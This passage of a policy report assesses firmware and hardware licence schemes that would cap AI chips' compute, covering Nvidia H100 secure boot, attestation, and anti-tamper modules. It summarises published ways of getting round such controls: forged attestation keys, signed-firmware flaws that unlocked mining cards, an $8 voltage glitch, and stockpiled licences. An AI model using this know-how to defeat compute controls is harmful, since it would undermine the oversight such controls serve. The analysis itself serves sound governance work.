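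But the regulator would have to answer a request every time a chip restarted. Petrie suggests automatic replies for chips the regulator has already approved. A data centre that keeps its machines off the internet would have to carry a request and a reply by hand for every chip after each power cut, and a fault in the regulator's computers could leave thousands of chips idle. The scheme would still be offline, since the chip would have no network connection, but it would lose much of the convenience of a stored licence.

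### Three months, six months and a year

Petrie estimates that a proof of concept would take three months to develop and a more robust version would take six months. In the best case, new chips and chips already sold could have the firmware within 12 months. A hardware version would follow on new chips in two to four years. It would use the same licence format so that regulators could keep their procedures and legal powers when the protection improved.

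These figures have little support. Petrie calls them rough and says the work depends on details of chip architecture that manufacturers do not publish. The main argument for them is that the control flow is simple. Petrie does not break down the six months between a robust version and deployment, though that time would have to cover outside testing, the regulator's licensing office, any new law and installation. Even Intel On Demand, whose circuits were built into the chips at the factory, took longer than a year.

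Other authors have repeated the estimate, which can make it look better supported than it is. Al Ramiah and colleagues, for example, take their "within a year" for offline licensing from the first page of Petrie's paper. CNAS was more cautious about on-chip mechanisms in general, expecting them to take months "in the most optimistic case, years in the most likely case".

The estimate also applies only to chips that check the firmware's signature, protect against rollback, and have permanent memory that the owner cannot easily change. Petrie infers from Nvidia's published description that the H100 has all three features.

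### Who has to sign, and who has to agree

A firmware budget needs the cooperation of the manufacturer, the regulator and, for chips already sold, the owner.

| Step | Signature required | What the owner of a chip already sold must do |
|---|---|---|
| Write the firmware, including the regulator's public key | Manufacturer's | Nothing |
| Install it and raise the minimum firmware version | None beyond the manufacturer's | Cooperate |
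| Prove that the installation is complete | The chip's own, by attestation | Send the report |
| Issue a licence | Regulator's | Apply for it and load it |
| Fix a flaw or change the regulator's key | Manufacturer's | Install the new version |

The regulator cannot start the scheme alone, because an ordinary chip will not run firmware that its manufacturer has not signed. The manufacturer, in turn, cannot easily impose the scheme on chips it has already sold. Until the owner installs the new firmware, the chip does not need a licence, so threatening to withhold one has no effect. Raising the minimum firmware version that the chip will accept is just as important as installing the update, because otherwise the owner could install it, send proof to the regulator and then go back to the old firmware. Petrie notes that current attestation reports may not include the minimum version, in which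 case the manufacturer would have to add it.

New chips are much easier to handle than older ones, because the manufacturer can load the firmware and set the minimum version at the factory. For older chips, Petrie's first choice is a law that compels owners to update. Without such a law, the Commerce Department could make the update a condition of favourable treatment when an owner next applies to buy chips, and the manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty.

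These inducements would have little effect on a smuggler, who has no warranty to lose and does not apply for permission. The update would therefore reach law-abiding owners first and might never reach the chips that most worry an export-control agency. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher's critique of the RAND and CNAS proposals, similarly argues that if some sufficiently powerful chips lack the control, an adversary will use those. Starting with new exports to risky destinations, as CNAS suggested, avoids the problem of consent but does nothing about chips already in those places.

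The manufacturer also needs a reason to take part, and Petrie expects it to be access to customers that export rules would otherwise bar it from supplying. CNAS (2024) took up this idea that December, recommending that the Commerce Department define security features and promise not to apply new restrictions to exported chips that had them. For Nvidia, such a promise could be worth far more than the cost of writing the firmware. The government would have to trust the firmware enough to give up a restriction in exchange.

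Petrie would have the regulator decide who gets a licence, because the manufacturer might approve doubtful applications to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal. Owners would send their chips' identity numbers to the regulator by e-mail or through a website, perhaps with details of the chips' location and purpose. The regulator would sign the licences, and the manufacturer could distribute them from its existing servers. Signing would be easy, since even 20 million licences a week, roughly one for every frontier AI chip in the world, is only 33 a second. Checking whether the applications are truthful would take many more people.

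### Stockpiles and stolen keys

An owner who expected the regulator to stop issuing licences could save them up. With 13 weekly licences issued in advance, a chip could run for three months after the regulator stopped, long enough for three runs of 10^26 FLOP in the example above. Petrie proposes making owners prove, through attestation, that they have used their old licences before they receive new ones. The regulator could then decide how large a reserve to allow. A small reserve would protect honest owners from delays, but each week of it would add a week to the time needed to stop a dishonest owner.

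This reply depends on the chip's attestation being accurate. The chip signs its reports with its own private key, and Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker with physical access may be able to extract such keys. Anyone who had the key could forge reports. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware, and in small tests they matched chips with up to 100% accuracy. Their method could help a regulator check which chip it was dealing with, but not how many licences the chip had used.

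The theft of the regulator's private key would be worse than any stockpile. To guard against it, Petrie suggests requiring signatures on each licence from several regulators, or from a set proportion of them, such as two-thirds. A thief would then have to steal keys from several institutions. The arrangement would also keep one government from cutting off another's chips by itself. However, it would make licences easier to refuse. If two-thirds of six regulators had to sign, any three could block a licence by not signing.

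Petrie proposes less protection for the manufacturer's signing key, saying only that it must stay secure. Someone who stole the key could sign firmware that ignored licences, and an employee could achieve the same by hiding a weakness in an official release. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any update to a governance mechanism unless several international parties had agreed to it. Today's chips check for the manufacturer's signature, so this protection would probably require new hardware. Rohlf thinks governments should assume that hostile states will target the source code and the computers of the engineers who write it.

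### One flawed release

One bad release could defeat the scheme, as a driver that Nvidia released by mistake defeated its mining limiter. To prevent flaws, Petrie proposes testing every version thoroughly, having independent auditors and researchers attack the design before release, and paying rewards to people who report weaknesses privately. If the manufacturer paid the rewards, it would also have a financial reason to get the design right. If someone still found a flaw, the manufacturer would issue a corrected version and tell owners to raise their chips' minimum firmware version so that the flawed one could no longer run.

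The regulator could put some pressure on owners who are slow to update by withholding their next licence until attestation showed that the chip was running the corrected firmware. This should work for many kinds of flaw, but not for the most serious kind, which lets the chip run without a licence, because the owner would then need nothing from the regulator. CNAS therefore wanted a hardened security module that would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date.

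Rohlf objects that a flaw in shared firmware allows a scalable attack. Rohlf argues that the cost of an attack should rise at least in proportion to the number of chips, which might happen if the attacker had to extract a different secret from each one. Petrie's licences contain a different identity number for each chip, which stops an owner from sharing a licence but does not make a firmware flaw harder to reuse.

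Rohlf acknowledges that the protected area of the iPhone, which also depends on signed code, has largely withstood attack in recent years. Petrie's design is small, and a small licence checker with few functions should be easier to test than most firmware. But Rohlf expects attackers to spend far more on breaking AI chips than phones, and concludes that any such control must be "near perfect" to have long-term value. This seems right for a treaty meant to last a decade, though a regulator that only needs to delay someone for a year could accept a less secure control.

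### Meters and physical attacks

The remaining weaknesses are in the meter and the halt. An owner might interfere with the signals that the meter counts, use the chip in a way that avoids the comparison between use and allowance, or disable the halt. To protect the meter, Petrie proposes taking several readings and comparing them. If they disagreed, the chip would discard the rest of its licence. The penalty is mild, at most 6.8 days of use with the sample licence, but an owner whose chips kept failing the test would have to keep applying for new licences, and the regulator might ask why. An honest owner with a faulty sensor would face the same penalty.

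The firmware could address the second weakness by tying the comparison to an operation that the chip must perform often and cannot easily do without. Petrie offers no specific defence against the third weakness and says that it will depend on how the manufacturer implements the halt. This is a substantial gap because the rest of the scheme relies on the halt. Ansari rates counters adapted from those on existing chips as the cheapest kind of meter and the weakest against a hostile owner, and would use them mainly for domestic regulation, where the companies cooperate.

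Petrie argues that physical attacks might need expensive equipment and might be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. This is plausible, but the paper contains no cost estimate and no test. Petrie ranks tamper-evident or tamper-proof packaging as only of medium importance and suggests unannounced inspections, which could also reveal missing chips. If inspectors found only 900 of an owner's 1,000 declared chips, the regulator could refuse further licences for the missing 100.

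A firmware budget has a better chance of meeting the standard set by *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which recommends periodic authorisation for AI chips and states that firmware measures "are not intended to achieve perfect security". It says they should reduce the expected number of working chips in smugglers' hands, alongside export controls and inspections. By that standard, a scheme that disabled 70% of smuggled chips would succeed, though a state trying to prevent one secret training run would still have to worry about the other 30%.

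### No public prototype

Nobody appears to have published a prototype or a security test of Petrie's design, though a paper estimated more than two and a half years ago that a proof of concept would take three months. In April 2026, Ansari cited an earlier review that had found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* describes an early demonstration from November 2024, but it was of a FlexHEG, not Petrie's design.

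Later publications have continued to discuss the idea. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2025* (2025), an account of a conference in Washington, lists hardware-enforced licences with periodic renewal among the proposals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) includes operating licences as one option for its sealed devices, and notes that a licence required for all use is in effect a remote off-switch. Petrie has since moved on to a design that builds the off-switch into the chip's circuits, but in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* still describes firmware as the fastest way to deploy an off-switch.

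No manufacturer is known to have tried to build a prototype, so the lack of one does not refute the three-month estimate. Outsiders cannot run test firmware on an ordinary H100 unless Nvidia signs it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that researchers without a manufacturer's help could test protective measures on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. A team could build the licence checks and the counter on an FPGA and invite others to attack them, but it could not find out this way how many spare fuses an H100 has or whether the H100's halt can be bypassed.

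## Nvidia's data-centre GPUs: the security that a firmware budget would rely on

Petrie's design depends on security features that Nvidia has already built into its GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip it sells for AI). Nvidia developed many of them for confidential computing, which lets customers run code on rented machines without the cloud company reading it. Nvidia introduced confidential computing to its GPUs with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and kept it in the next generation, Blackwell.

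Nvidia has published only outlines of how these features work. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed more of the design by recording the traffic between Nvidia's driver and an H100 and comparing it with Nvidia's patents. They could not see the firmware running inside the chip, so parts of their account are inferred.

### From power-on to a signed report

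An H100 contains several small control processors besides the circuits that do the arithmetic. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts the chain of checks, the GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the chip, and SEC2 handles much of confidential computing. Both Gu and colleagues and the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describe a start-up sequence with four main steps.

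1. When the power comes on, the FSP runs code from read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture. This code checks the signature on the FSP's own firmware. On some boards a separate security chip checks it as well.
2. The driver on the host computer gives the FSP a small loader program with Nvidia's signature. The FSP checks the signature and starts the loader.
3. The loader checks the GSP's main firmware and starts it.
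4. The GSP then starts SEC2, according to an Nvidia engineer, though outsiders cannot observe this step.

The older Ampere generation, which includes the A100, has no FSP in its chain. Its driver has to coordinate several stages of code on SEC2 and the GSP, and the checks begin in SEC2's read-only memory. On Hopper and Blackwell, the driver sends the FSP one message and waits for the result. Having fewer stages should reduce the room for mistakes, but outsiders can't inspect the FSP's code to confirm this.

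The third step matters most for a compute budget, because the GSP's main firmware is a natural place for a licence checker. Nvidia usually ships this firmware with its driver, which loads it from the host computer at every start, so only rollback protection would stop the owner from supplying an older release that contains no budget. Petrie inferred that the H100 has this protection, but neither the Linux kernel documentation nor the start-up sequence that Gu and colleagues describe includes a check for a minimum version. Nvidia would have to confirm whether the protection covers this firmware.

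The location of the keys is only partly public. The driver sends the FSP a public key along with the loader's signature. That key can show the loader is genuine only if the chip checks it against a value it already holds, and the public description doesn't cover this check. More is documented about the chip's secret identity key, which Nvidia burns into fuses during manufacture. Each chip gets a different key, and Nvidia's patents indicate that only SEC2 can read it.

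The chip combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which signs its attestation reports. Each report holds 64 measurement records. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates back to Nvidia and asks an Nvidia service whether any of them has been revoked. The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes for the firmware and driver versions named in the report. A genuine but outdated release could presumably match its reference values, so a regulator would need its own list of acceptable versions, or Nvidia would have to withdraw the reference values for old ones.

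Petrie's scheme also needs somewhere to record used licences. The FSP gives access to stored settings, such as whether memory error correction is on, but authorised software can change these, so they are a poor model for a licence record. NVIDIA's *Version 580.126.16(Linux)*, a set of driver release notes, describes a firmware fix that allows writes to one-time-programmable memory at most once an hour, and only when a "lifetime" figure crosses a 1% threshold. This suggests that some Nvidia GPUs already add to a one-way record while in use, which is a more promising model. If the figure advances in steps of 1%, the chip would make about 100 such writes over its life. Nvidia does not explain what the figure measures or how much of this memory is free.

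It is unclear even which processor does what. According to a 2023 Nvidia talk, the FSP handles attestation, but according to the patents, SEC2 does. The Linux kernel documentation excludes SEC2 from the start-up chain on both Hopper and Blackwell, whereas Gu and colleagues infer from Nvidia's driver that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell. They consider the discrepancy over attestation harmless for a cloud customer, who has to trust both processors anyway. But a regulator's auditors would have to know which processor's code to examine.

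### Protection for people who rent

Confidential computing is designed for machines whose operator may be hostile. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the attacker may control the host's operating system, try to install different GPU firmware, or remove and reinsert a GPU. This attacker has much in common with an owner who wants to escape a compute budget.

But Nvidia's design relies on trusting the customer. The customer's protected virtual machine runs Nvidia's driver, configures the GPU and requests the attestation report. An owner trying to evade a budget might control both the virtual machine and the host, so the barrier between them would not stop the owner. The budget therefore could not depend on the driver working as Nvidia intended.

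Confidential computing is also optional. When it is off, an administrator on the host can read and change many of the GPU's control registers, the small memory cells that hold its settings. Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space in both modes. About 8% returned a value in ordinary mode, but only 1,042 (0.02%) did in confidential mode. Nvidia has not documented what those 1,042 do. A regulator could require owners to leave confidential mode on, or the manufacturer could protect the meter and the halt separately. The first option may not suit large training runs, because the set-up of the researchers' eight-H100 server supported confidential computing on only one GPU at a time. However, Chutes, an AI cloud company, describes a mode that covers all eight GPUs on a Hopper board.

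Besides clock cycles, the H100's existing counters measure floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, according to Ansari, who cites RAND. The traffic counters could be especially useful because they might show whether a chip is working alone or as part of a large training run. Nvidia did not design the counters to resist tampering by the chip's owner.

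Confidential mode does not fully isolate the GPU either. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GSP but leaves some accompanying information exposed. A hostile host could follow the activity and might be able to make the GPU repeat or skip commands. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. Designers of compute budgets should therefore keep the whole licence check inside the chip.

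Gu and colleagues place "sophisticated physical attacks", such as opening the package to probe the wiring inside, outside the threat model. They say the dense packaging makes such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This supports Petrie's view that physical attacks would be hard to repeat on thousands of chips, but Gu and colleagues give no success rate or cost. Chutes reports that Nvidia also excludes devices that tap the wiring between GPUs on a board. RAND, as quoted earlier, reached the same conclusion about the H100's defences. The exclusion may be acceptable to a customer worried about a dishonest cloud employee, because guards and cameras make it hard for the employee to spend hours with an open server, but the guards are no obstacle to the data centre's owner, who controls them.

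### Forged reports

Physical attacks on confidential computing became much cheaper in 2025. On 28 October, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published *TEE.fail*, which describes an attack on trusted execution environments, the protected areas in which confidential code runs. Nvidia's version works only alongside a similar protection on the server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD. The researchers extracted secret keys from such processors, including Intel machines with every security update installed. They needed physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment, according to The Hacker News (2025). *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time at about 15 minutes.

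With the stolen keys, the researchers could run AI work outside any protected area and still pass the checks for Nvidia's confidential computing. Two other attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had defeated the protections on older Intel servers a few weeks earlier.

The servers already in use will not be fixed. The weakness is in the way the processors encrypt memory, which Intel cannot change with an update. Intel (2025) repeated that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no mitigations for the same reason.

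*TEE.fail* would not by itself defeat a compute budget. The attack stole keys from Intel and AMD processors but did not replace the GPU's firmware, so a GPU that had used up its allowance would still halt. The danger is to the attestation reports that Petrie's regulator would rely on. An owner would need the GPU's own key to forge them, and Nvidia keeps that key inside the chip. It should be harder to extract than the Intel and AMD keys, but those were also supposed to be safe.

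One response is to tie attestation to a known building. *Mind the Gap* proposes that the data centre's operator, as well as the chip's manufacturer, should vouch for each machine, and reports that Intel has announced a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement. This helps a customer who trusts the operator, but under a compute budget the operator is the party that might cheat, so an inspector or another independent party would have to vouch for the machines instead.

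### Flaws that give access to the host

Many flaws that security researchers consider severe would be of little use to an owner trying to escape a compute budget. In April 2026, three research teams published attacks on the memory of Ampere cards that let an ordinary user take over the host computer, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). The attackers needed only the ability to run programs on the GPU. Nvidia had recommended memory error correction against such attacks, according to Amir's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026). In August, another attack defeated error correction on an RTX A6000 workstation card, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

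These attacks are alarming for a cloud company with many customers on one machine, but an owner already controls the host and gains nothing by taking it over. The attacked cards also use a different type of memory from the H100. A budget's designer should still keep the meter out of the GPU's main memory, where corrupted data might change the count.

Other flaws have affected the firmware around the GPU. In September 2025, The Hacker News reported two flaws in the management controllers of Supermicro's server boards that could let malicious firmware past the board's security checks. In August 2026, the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE's database entry *CVE-2026-47626* (2026) rated a flaw in the firmware of Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer, at 8.2 out of 10. An attacker who already had high privileges might use it to run their own code. Nvidia released fixes for several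 DGX Spark flaws that week, according to *NVIDIA Releases Security Fixes for UFM Enterprise and DGX Spark* (Son, 2026).

### Flaws that remove a limit

A compute budget fails if the chip's owner can run firmware that lacks it or disable its enforcement. Researchers have done the equivalent on several Nvidia products, though none of the cases below involves a Hopper or Blackwell chip.

Two security flaws have been reported in Nvidia's processors for robots, cars and other devices. Kaiser, in *Security Advisory*, describes a flaw in the Linux software for Nvidia's Jetson computers that let someone with physical access bypass secure boot. Nvidia can fix software of this type with an update. Red Hot Cyber reports a flaw in the start-up code of an older chip, the Tegra X2, that could let anyone with access to a USB port bypass secure boot on every device that uses the chip. Nvidia cannot repair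 this flaw in chips already sold, because the code is in read-only memory. The H100's checks also begin in read-only memory, so a mistake there would last as long as the chip.

The closest precedent for a compute budget is the CMP 170HX, one of the mining cards that Nvidia sold in 2021 alongside its limited gaming cards. It uses the same chip design as the A100, but Nvidia reduced its computing speed and allowed access to only 8 or 10 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia recorded these restrictions, which it described as permanent, in one-time fuses.

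In June 2026, Jon Pry of Arizona State University published a way to remove most of the restrictions on Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining card, according to King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026). The method uses only software and does not require Nvidia's signing key, special equipment or opening the card. Pry took control of the card's security processor through a flaw in a program that Nvidia had signed. The fuses stayed blown, but the restrictions were applied by firmware that read the fuses. The signature check passed because the signature was genuine, as with the driver that Nvidia released by mistake in 2021.

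Soon after the discovery, cards that had sold for $100 to $200 appeared in some listings at $1,200 to $2,000, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000*. Nvidia had built the cards from lower-grade chips and some of the hidden memory was unreliable, so many cards worked dependably with only 32 to 40 gigabytes.

In November 2026, an engineer known as Kate unlocked the card's full 80 gigabytes by a different route, an electrical attack on the hardware. The widely repeated claim that the unlocked card beats an A100 rests on a single benchmark (Amir, 2026, *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*). Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*, put the cost of the attack at $8. The example of a physical attack at the start of this report assumed $20,000 a chip. That may be reasonable for hardware that detects tampering, but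 an ordinary card might cost almost nothing to attack.

Pry's software did not remove all of the card's restrictions. Nvidia had left out components that the card needs for its full connection to the host, and software cannot add them. Certain memory settings and the fastest connection speeds also stayed locked, though Pry said only that no way to unlock them had been found.

In October, modders removed a limit that had held one type of AI arithmetic to half speed on three generations of Nvidia's gaming cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*. The RTX 4090's peak rate for that arithmetic doubled, but real programs gained much less. The modders used a firmware flaw, and three separate projects offered the unlock. Any owner could therefore copy the method, which makes it a scalable attack.

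King of Computer Media suggests that Pry's work also undermines trust in Hopper chips, such as the H100, and in Blackwell chips. But Pry attacked an older type of security processor, called Falcon, and Gu and colleagues describe the H100's three control processors as a newer design, so we cannot assume that the H100 has the same flaw. The outlook is worse for the A100, because it shares the mining card's chip design and belongs to the generation with the older start-up chain. A regulator that wanted to include A100s in a firmware budget would first have to establish whether Pry's method works on them.

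Nvidia could presumably fix the flaw in the signed program, and a cloud company would install the fix to protect its customers. But without rollback protection, an owner who does not want the fix may be able to keep the flawed version on the chip permanently.

### Cheaper flaws for both sides

AI models can now find many software flaws far more cheaply than human specialists. The account of Pry's work by King of Computer Media does not mention help from AI. There is little public evidence on how well models do with GPU firmware in particular, but they will probably make its flaws cheaper to find.

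AI mainly lowers the cost of developing an attack, not the cost of applying it to each chip. Suppose a reusable firmware flaw once cost $5 million to find and now costs $100,000. Spread over 100,000 chips, that cost falls from $50 a chip to $1, while an attack that requires someone to open every chip costs about as much as before. AI therefore weakens firmware limits relative to hardware that an attacker has to defeat one chip at a time.

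Defenders can use the same models, and Nvidia has the source code and design documents, whereas outsiders mostly have to work from compiled programs. Nvidia can also search for flaws before release. Standard code-checking tools miss the type of flaw that Pry used, but a model that took account of how the hardware works might have caught it. Nvidia would lose part of its advantage if someone stole the source code, as an intruder reportedly did with the code for the mining limiter.

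A defender also has to find every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose that a new release contains ten, and that Nvidia's search has an independent 90% chance of catching each. The chance of catching all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If the detection rate were 99%, the chance of catching all ten would be about 90%. If there were only two flaws, a search with a 90% detection rate would catch both 81% of the time. These figures are invented, but they support Petrie's preference for a small licence checker, which would probably have fewer flaws. A very small program might even allow a machine-checked proof that certain errors are absent.

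Nvidia finalises the code in a chip's read-only memory before manufacture, using the best tools of that year, but attackers can examine it with better models for as long as the chip remains in use. More secure code would have done little to stop the $8 attack on the mining card, which targeted the hardware.

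## Tamper-responsive cryptographic modules: what anti-tamper hardware has achieved

The mining card that an engineer unlocked with an $8 attack had no sensors to detect the interference. For decades, banks have used hardware security modules, which are small computers with such sensors in a strong case. A module stores secret keys and uses them for jobs such as checking the PINs that customers type into cash machines. If someone tries to break in, it erases the keys. Anderson (2020) explains in *Tamper Resistance* that banks wanted separate hardware because ordinary operating systems could not protect PINs, particularly from the banks' own staff. A compute budget has a similar problem, since the people who look after the chip may want to defeat the budget.

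### How a module detects an intruder

In the earliest modules, opening the lid cut power to the key memory and erased the keys, so bank staff had to reload them whenever maintenance engineers changed the batteries. Attackers could avoid triggering this by cutting through the case, so manufacturers added light sensors and tilt switches. But a dishonest engineer could disable those on one visit and take the keys on the next. By about 2000, the better modules had a core sealed in solid epoxy, with the batteries and other serviceable parts outside it.

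A skilled attacker with enough time could get through the epoxy too, so the best modules also have a mesh of fine conducting lines around the electronics. Cutting or drilling breaks a line, which triggers the erasure. The IBM 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, had four overlapping zig-zag patterns of conductor in a plastic sheet. IBM embedded the sheet in a chemically similar material to make the lines hard to find. Backup batteries power the protection when the module is unplugged. The better modules also have temperature and radiation alarms, because extreme cold or radiation can leave traces of the keys in memory.

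Erasing the keys is enough for a bank, because the keys are what a thief wants, but an AI chip would still have its valuable computing power after losing its keys. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of their study of FlexHEG, therefore want tampering to disable the chip permanently if the aim is to control its future use. A designer could instead encrypt firmware that the chip needs and erase the decryption key. But they warn that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak the unencrypted firmware, which might make every disabled chip usable again.

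### Few devices reach the top level

The US government's standard for these modules, FIPS 140, dates from 1994 and has four levels. Licensed laboratories test each product, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviews the results with its Canadian counterpart. In outline, the levels require the following physical protection.

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts; software alone can qualify |
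| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases the keys if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | A complete shell that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys, with protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 of FIPS 140 is much larger than one would expect from the numbering. IBM engineers originally proposed six levels, and the government adopted the first three and the sixth, which became Level 4. Anderson reports that experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack. A claim that an AI chip's enclosure meets FIPS 140 would therefore be little evidence of tamper resistance unless it specified the level.

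Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale at Level 4 in April 2025, all from IBM or a smaller American company, Private Machines. The devices were certified under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard. One of them, IBM's current 4770 module, reached Level 4 in August 2023, according to NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023). But on 21 September 2026 all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list. Customers can keep using the devices in existing systems, but federal agencies buying new ones need products certified under FIPS 140-3, according to Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3*.

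The replacements are not ready. On 26 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed both versions of the 4770 still under review for FIPS 140-3. A Utimaco module was at the stage where the laboratory answers NIST's comments. It is designed for Level 4 physical protection, according to Utimaco's *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*. A successor from Private Machines was in the queue in September 2025 but does not appear on the November 2026 list. The number of active Level 4 certificates may therefore have fallen from four to zero, although the devices are no weaker than before.

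ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* reported that FIPS 140-3 certification takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost $200,000 or more. It also reported a queue of nearly two years before NIST's review could begin. That queue now seems much shorter. Of the 13 modules waiting for review on 26 November, nine had joined the queue within the previous month, and the other four came from one memory manufacturer. A software module went through NIST's part of the process in 81 days in spring 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Anti-tamper hardware may take longer, and the laboratory has to test it before NIST sees it.

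Even 18 months is a long time for an AI chip that its owner may replace after two or three years. A certificate also covers only the hardware and firmware versions it names. If someone found a flaw in a certified chip, the regulator might have to choose between leaving the flaw in place and allowing an uncertified fix.

### The software break of the IBM 4758

The IBM 4758 was the first commercial module certified at the highest level, and it is also the best-known module to have been broken. Clayton and Bond (2001), in *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, showed that a bank insider with about 20 minutes of access and $995 of equipment could extract the module's keys entirely through its software interface, without penetrating the shell. The flaw was in CCA, IBM's banking software. According to the University of Cambridge's answers to common questions, only modules running CCA were affected.

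The government had validated the module's physical security but not this software, as Finextra's *Students crack bank security systems* reported at the time. IBM had also used mathematical proof to verify the underlying operating system. But CCA had to remain compatible with older devices and inherited many of their weaknesses. Most other manufacturers' modules were worse, according to Anderson, and Visa sometimes required new operations that introduced weaknesses across all of them. Many banks now buy secure modules to satisfy the rules but rely on other access controls to protect them from attack.

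A sealed AI chip would also have to accept licences, firmware updates and ordinary work from its host computer. A flaw in how it handles any of these could be exploited at the same scale as a flaw in an unsealed chip. Anderson describes a 2019 case in which two researchers found a software flaw in a Gemalto module that let them install their own firmware. A similar flaw in an AI chip would let an attacker remove the compute budget without triggering any sensors. Anti-tamper hardware makes physical attacks more expensive, but the licence checker has to be just as small and well tested as in a firmware scheme.

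### No public break of the shell

Anderson and a group of students worked on the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and "never figured out how to attack the hardware". Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the Level 4 devices on sale in 2025. This record is far better than that of Nvidia's mining limiter, and it is reasonably good evidence that the shell would stop a smuggler or a company trying to avoid a licence fee.

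The lack of a publicly known break of the 4770 is only weak evidence that states cannot break it, because a government that had found a way in would keep quiet so that it could keep using the method. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably compromise the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost of compromising each additional device. That cost is the most important missing number for a compute budget, because an attacker would have to pay it for every chip in the fleet.

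Certification does not provide the number either. IBM divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and its 4758 was certified to stop the third group. Anderson considers these classes dated, because outsiders can now rent equipment that only large organisations used to have. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that FIPS 140-3 was not designed explicitly to cover nation-state attackers, and that no commercial testing service can fully imitate the most capable states, so a manufacturer could not settle the question by hiring one. Manufacturers also publish little about their sensors, probably because secrecy is part of the defence, which makes the sensors harder for a treaty partner to judge.

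Banks also keep their modules in guarded computer rooms. An attacker could buy a 4758 for about $4,000 and practise on it, but would then have to reach the bank's own module without being caught. The owner of an AI chip would not face this obstacle.

### Seals and inspectors

A treaty that only needs to detect tampering could use simpler hardware, such as tamper-evident seals, which probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Nuclear inspectors use these seals and round-the-clock cameras to monitor nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne think both methods could be fairly easy to adapt to data centres, which typically have cameras already. They note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but still expect that tampering with a large share of a data centre's chips would be hard to hide.

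The difficulty depends on the inspectors as much as on the seals, because even a perfect seal is useless if nobody checks it. In the earlier example, an owner who had altered 500 chips had about a 0.7% chance of escaping a random check of 1% of the fleet, provided that inspectors recognised every broken seal. If they recognised only one in ten, the chance would rise to about 61%. Checking 10% of the fleet would bring it back down to about 0.7%, so inspectors can make up for a poor seal by checking more chips.

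Inspectors also need to understand what they are looking at. Banks that used epoxy-filled modules expected a guard to accompany the maintenance engineer and notice any cutting or drilling. Anderson thinks this was too much to ask of a minimum-wage guard watching a specialist repair exotic equipment. Inspectors in a data centre would have the same problem on a larger scale, because technicians there open machines and replace parts every day for legitimate reasons.

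### What does not carry over to an AI chip

The IBM 4758 card fitted inside an ordinary PC, but Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the 72 chips in an NVL72 rack can produce about 86 kilowatts. A tamper-responsive shell would have to let all of that heat out. A shell between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. A shell around both would need openings for air or liquid pipes, which an attacker might also use.

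Data has to cross the shell as well. A bank's module exchanges short messages with its host, whereas an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips. Traffic between chips in separate enclosures needs encryption, or someone could read or change it on the way. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting it all would take about 3% of the H100's computing power, though dedicated circuits might do it more efficiently. Any added delay would also slow training, because the chips have to wait for one another.

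Repairs are another difficulty, because chips fail but nobody should be able to open a secure enclosure once it is sealed. If 5% of chips failed each year, an enclosure with eight chips would have a 34% annual chance of at least one failure, and an enclosure with 72 chips would have a 98% chance. The manufacturer could include spare chips, as makers of solid-state drives include spare memory, but this works only if the network can route around the failed ones. Smaller enclosures reduce the problem but have to fit each type of chip more closely, so they take longer to design.

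False alarms would also be more costly for AI chips. Staff can usually reload a bank module's keys if it erases them by mistake, but an AI chip that permanently disabled itself would be scrap. With one false alarm per thousand chips a year, the owner of 100,000 chips costing $30,000 each would lose 100 chips annually, worth $3 million, or only 0.1% of the fleet's value. The interruptions might matter more, since a false alarm would stop some part of the cluster every three or four days.

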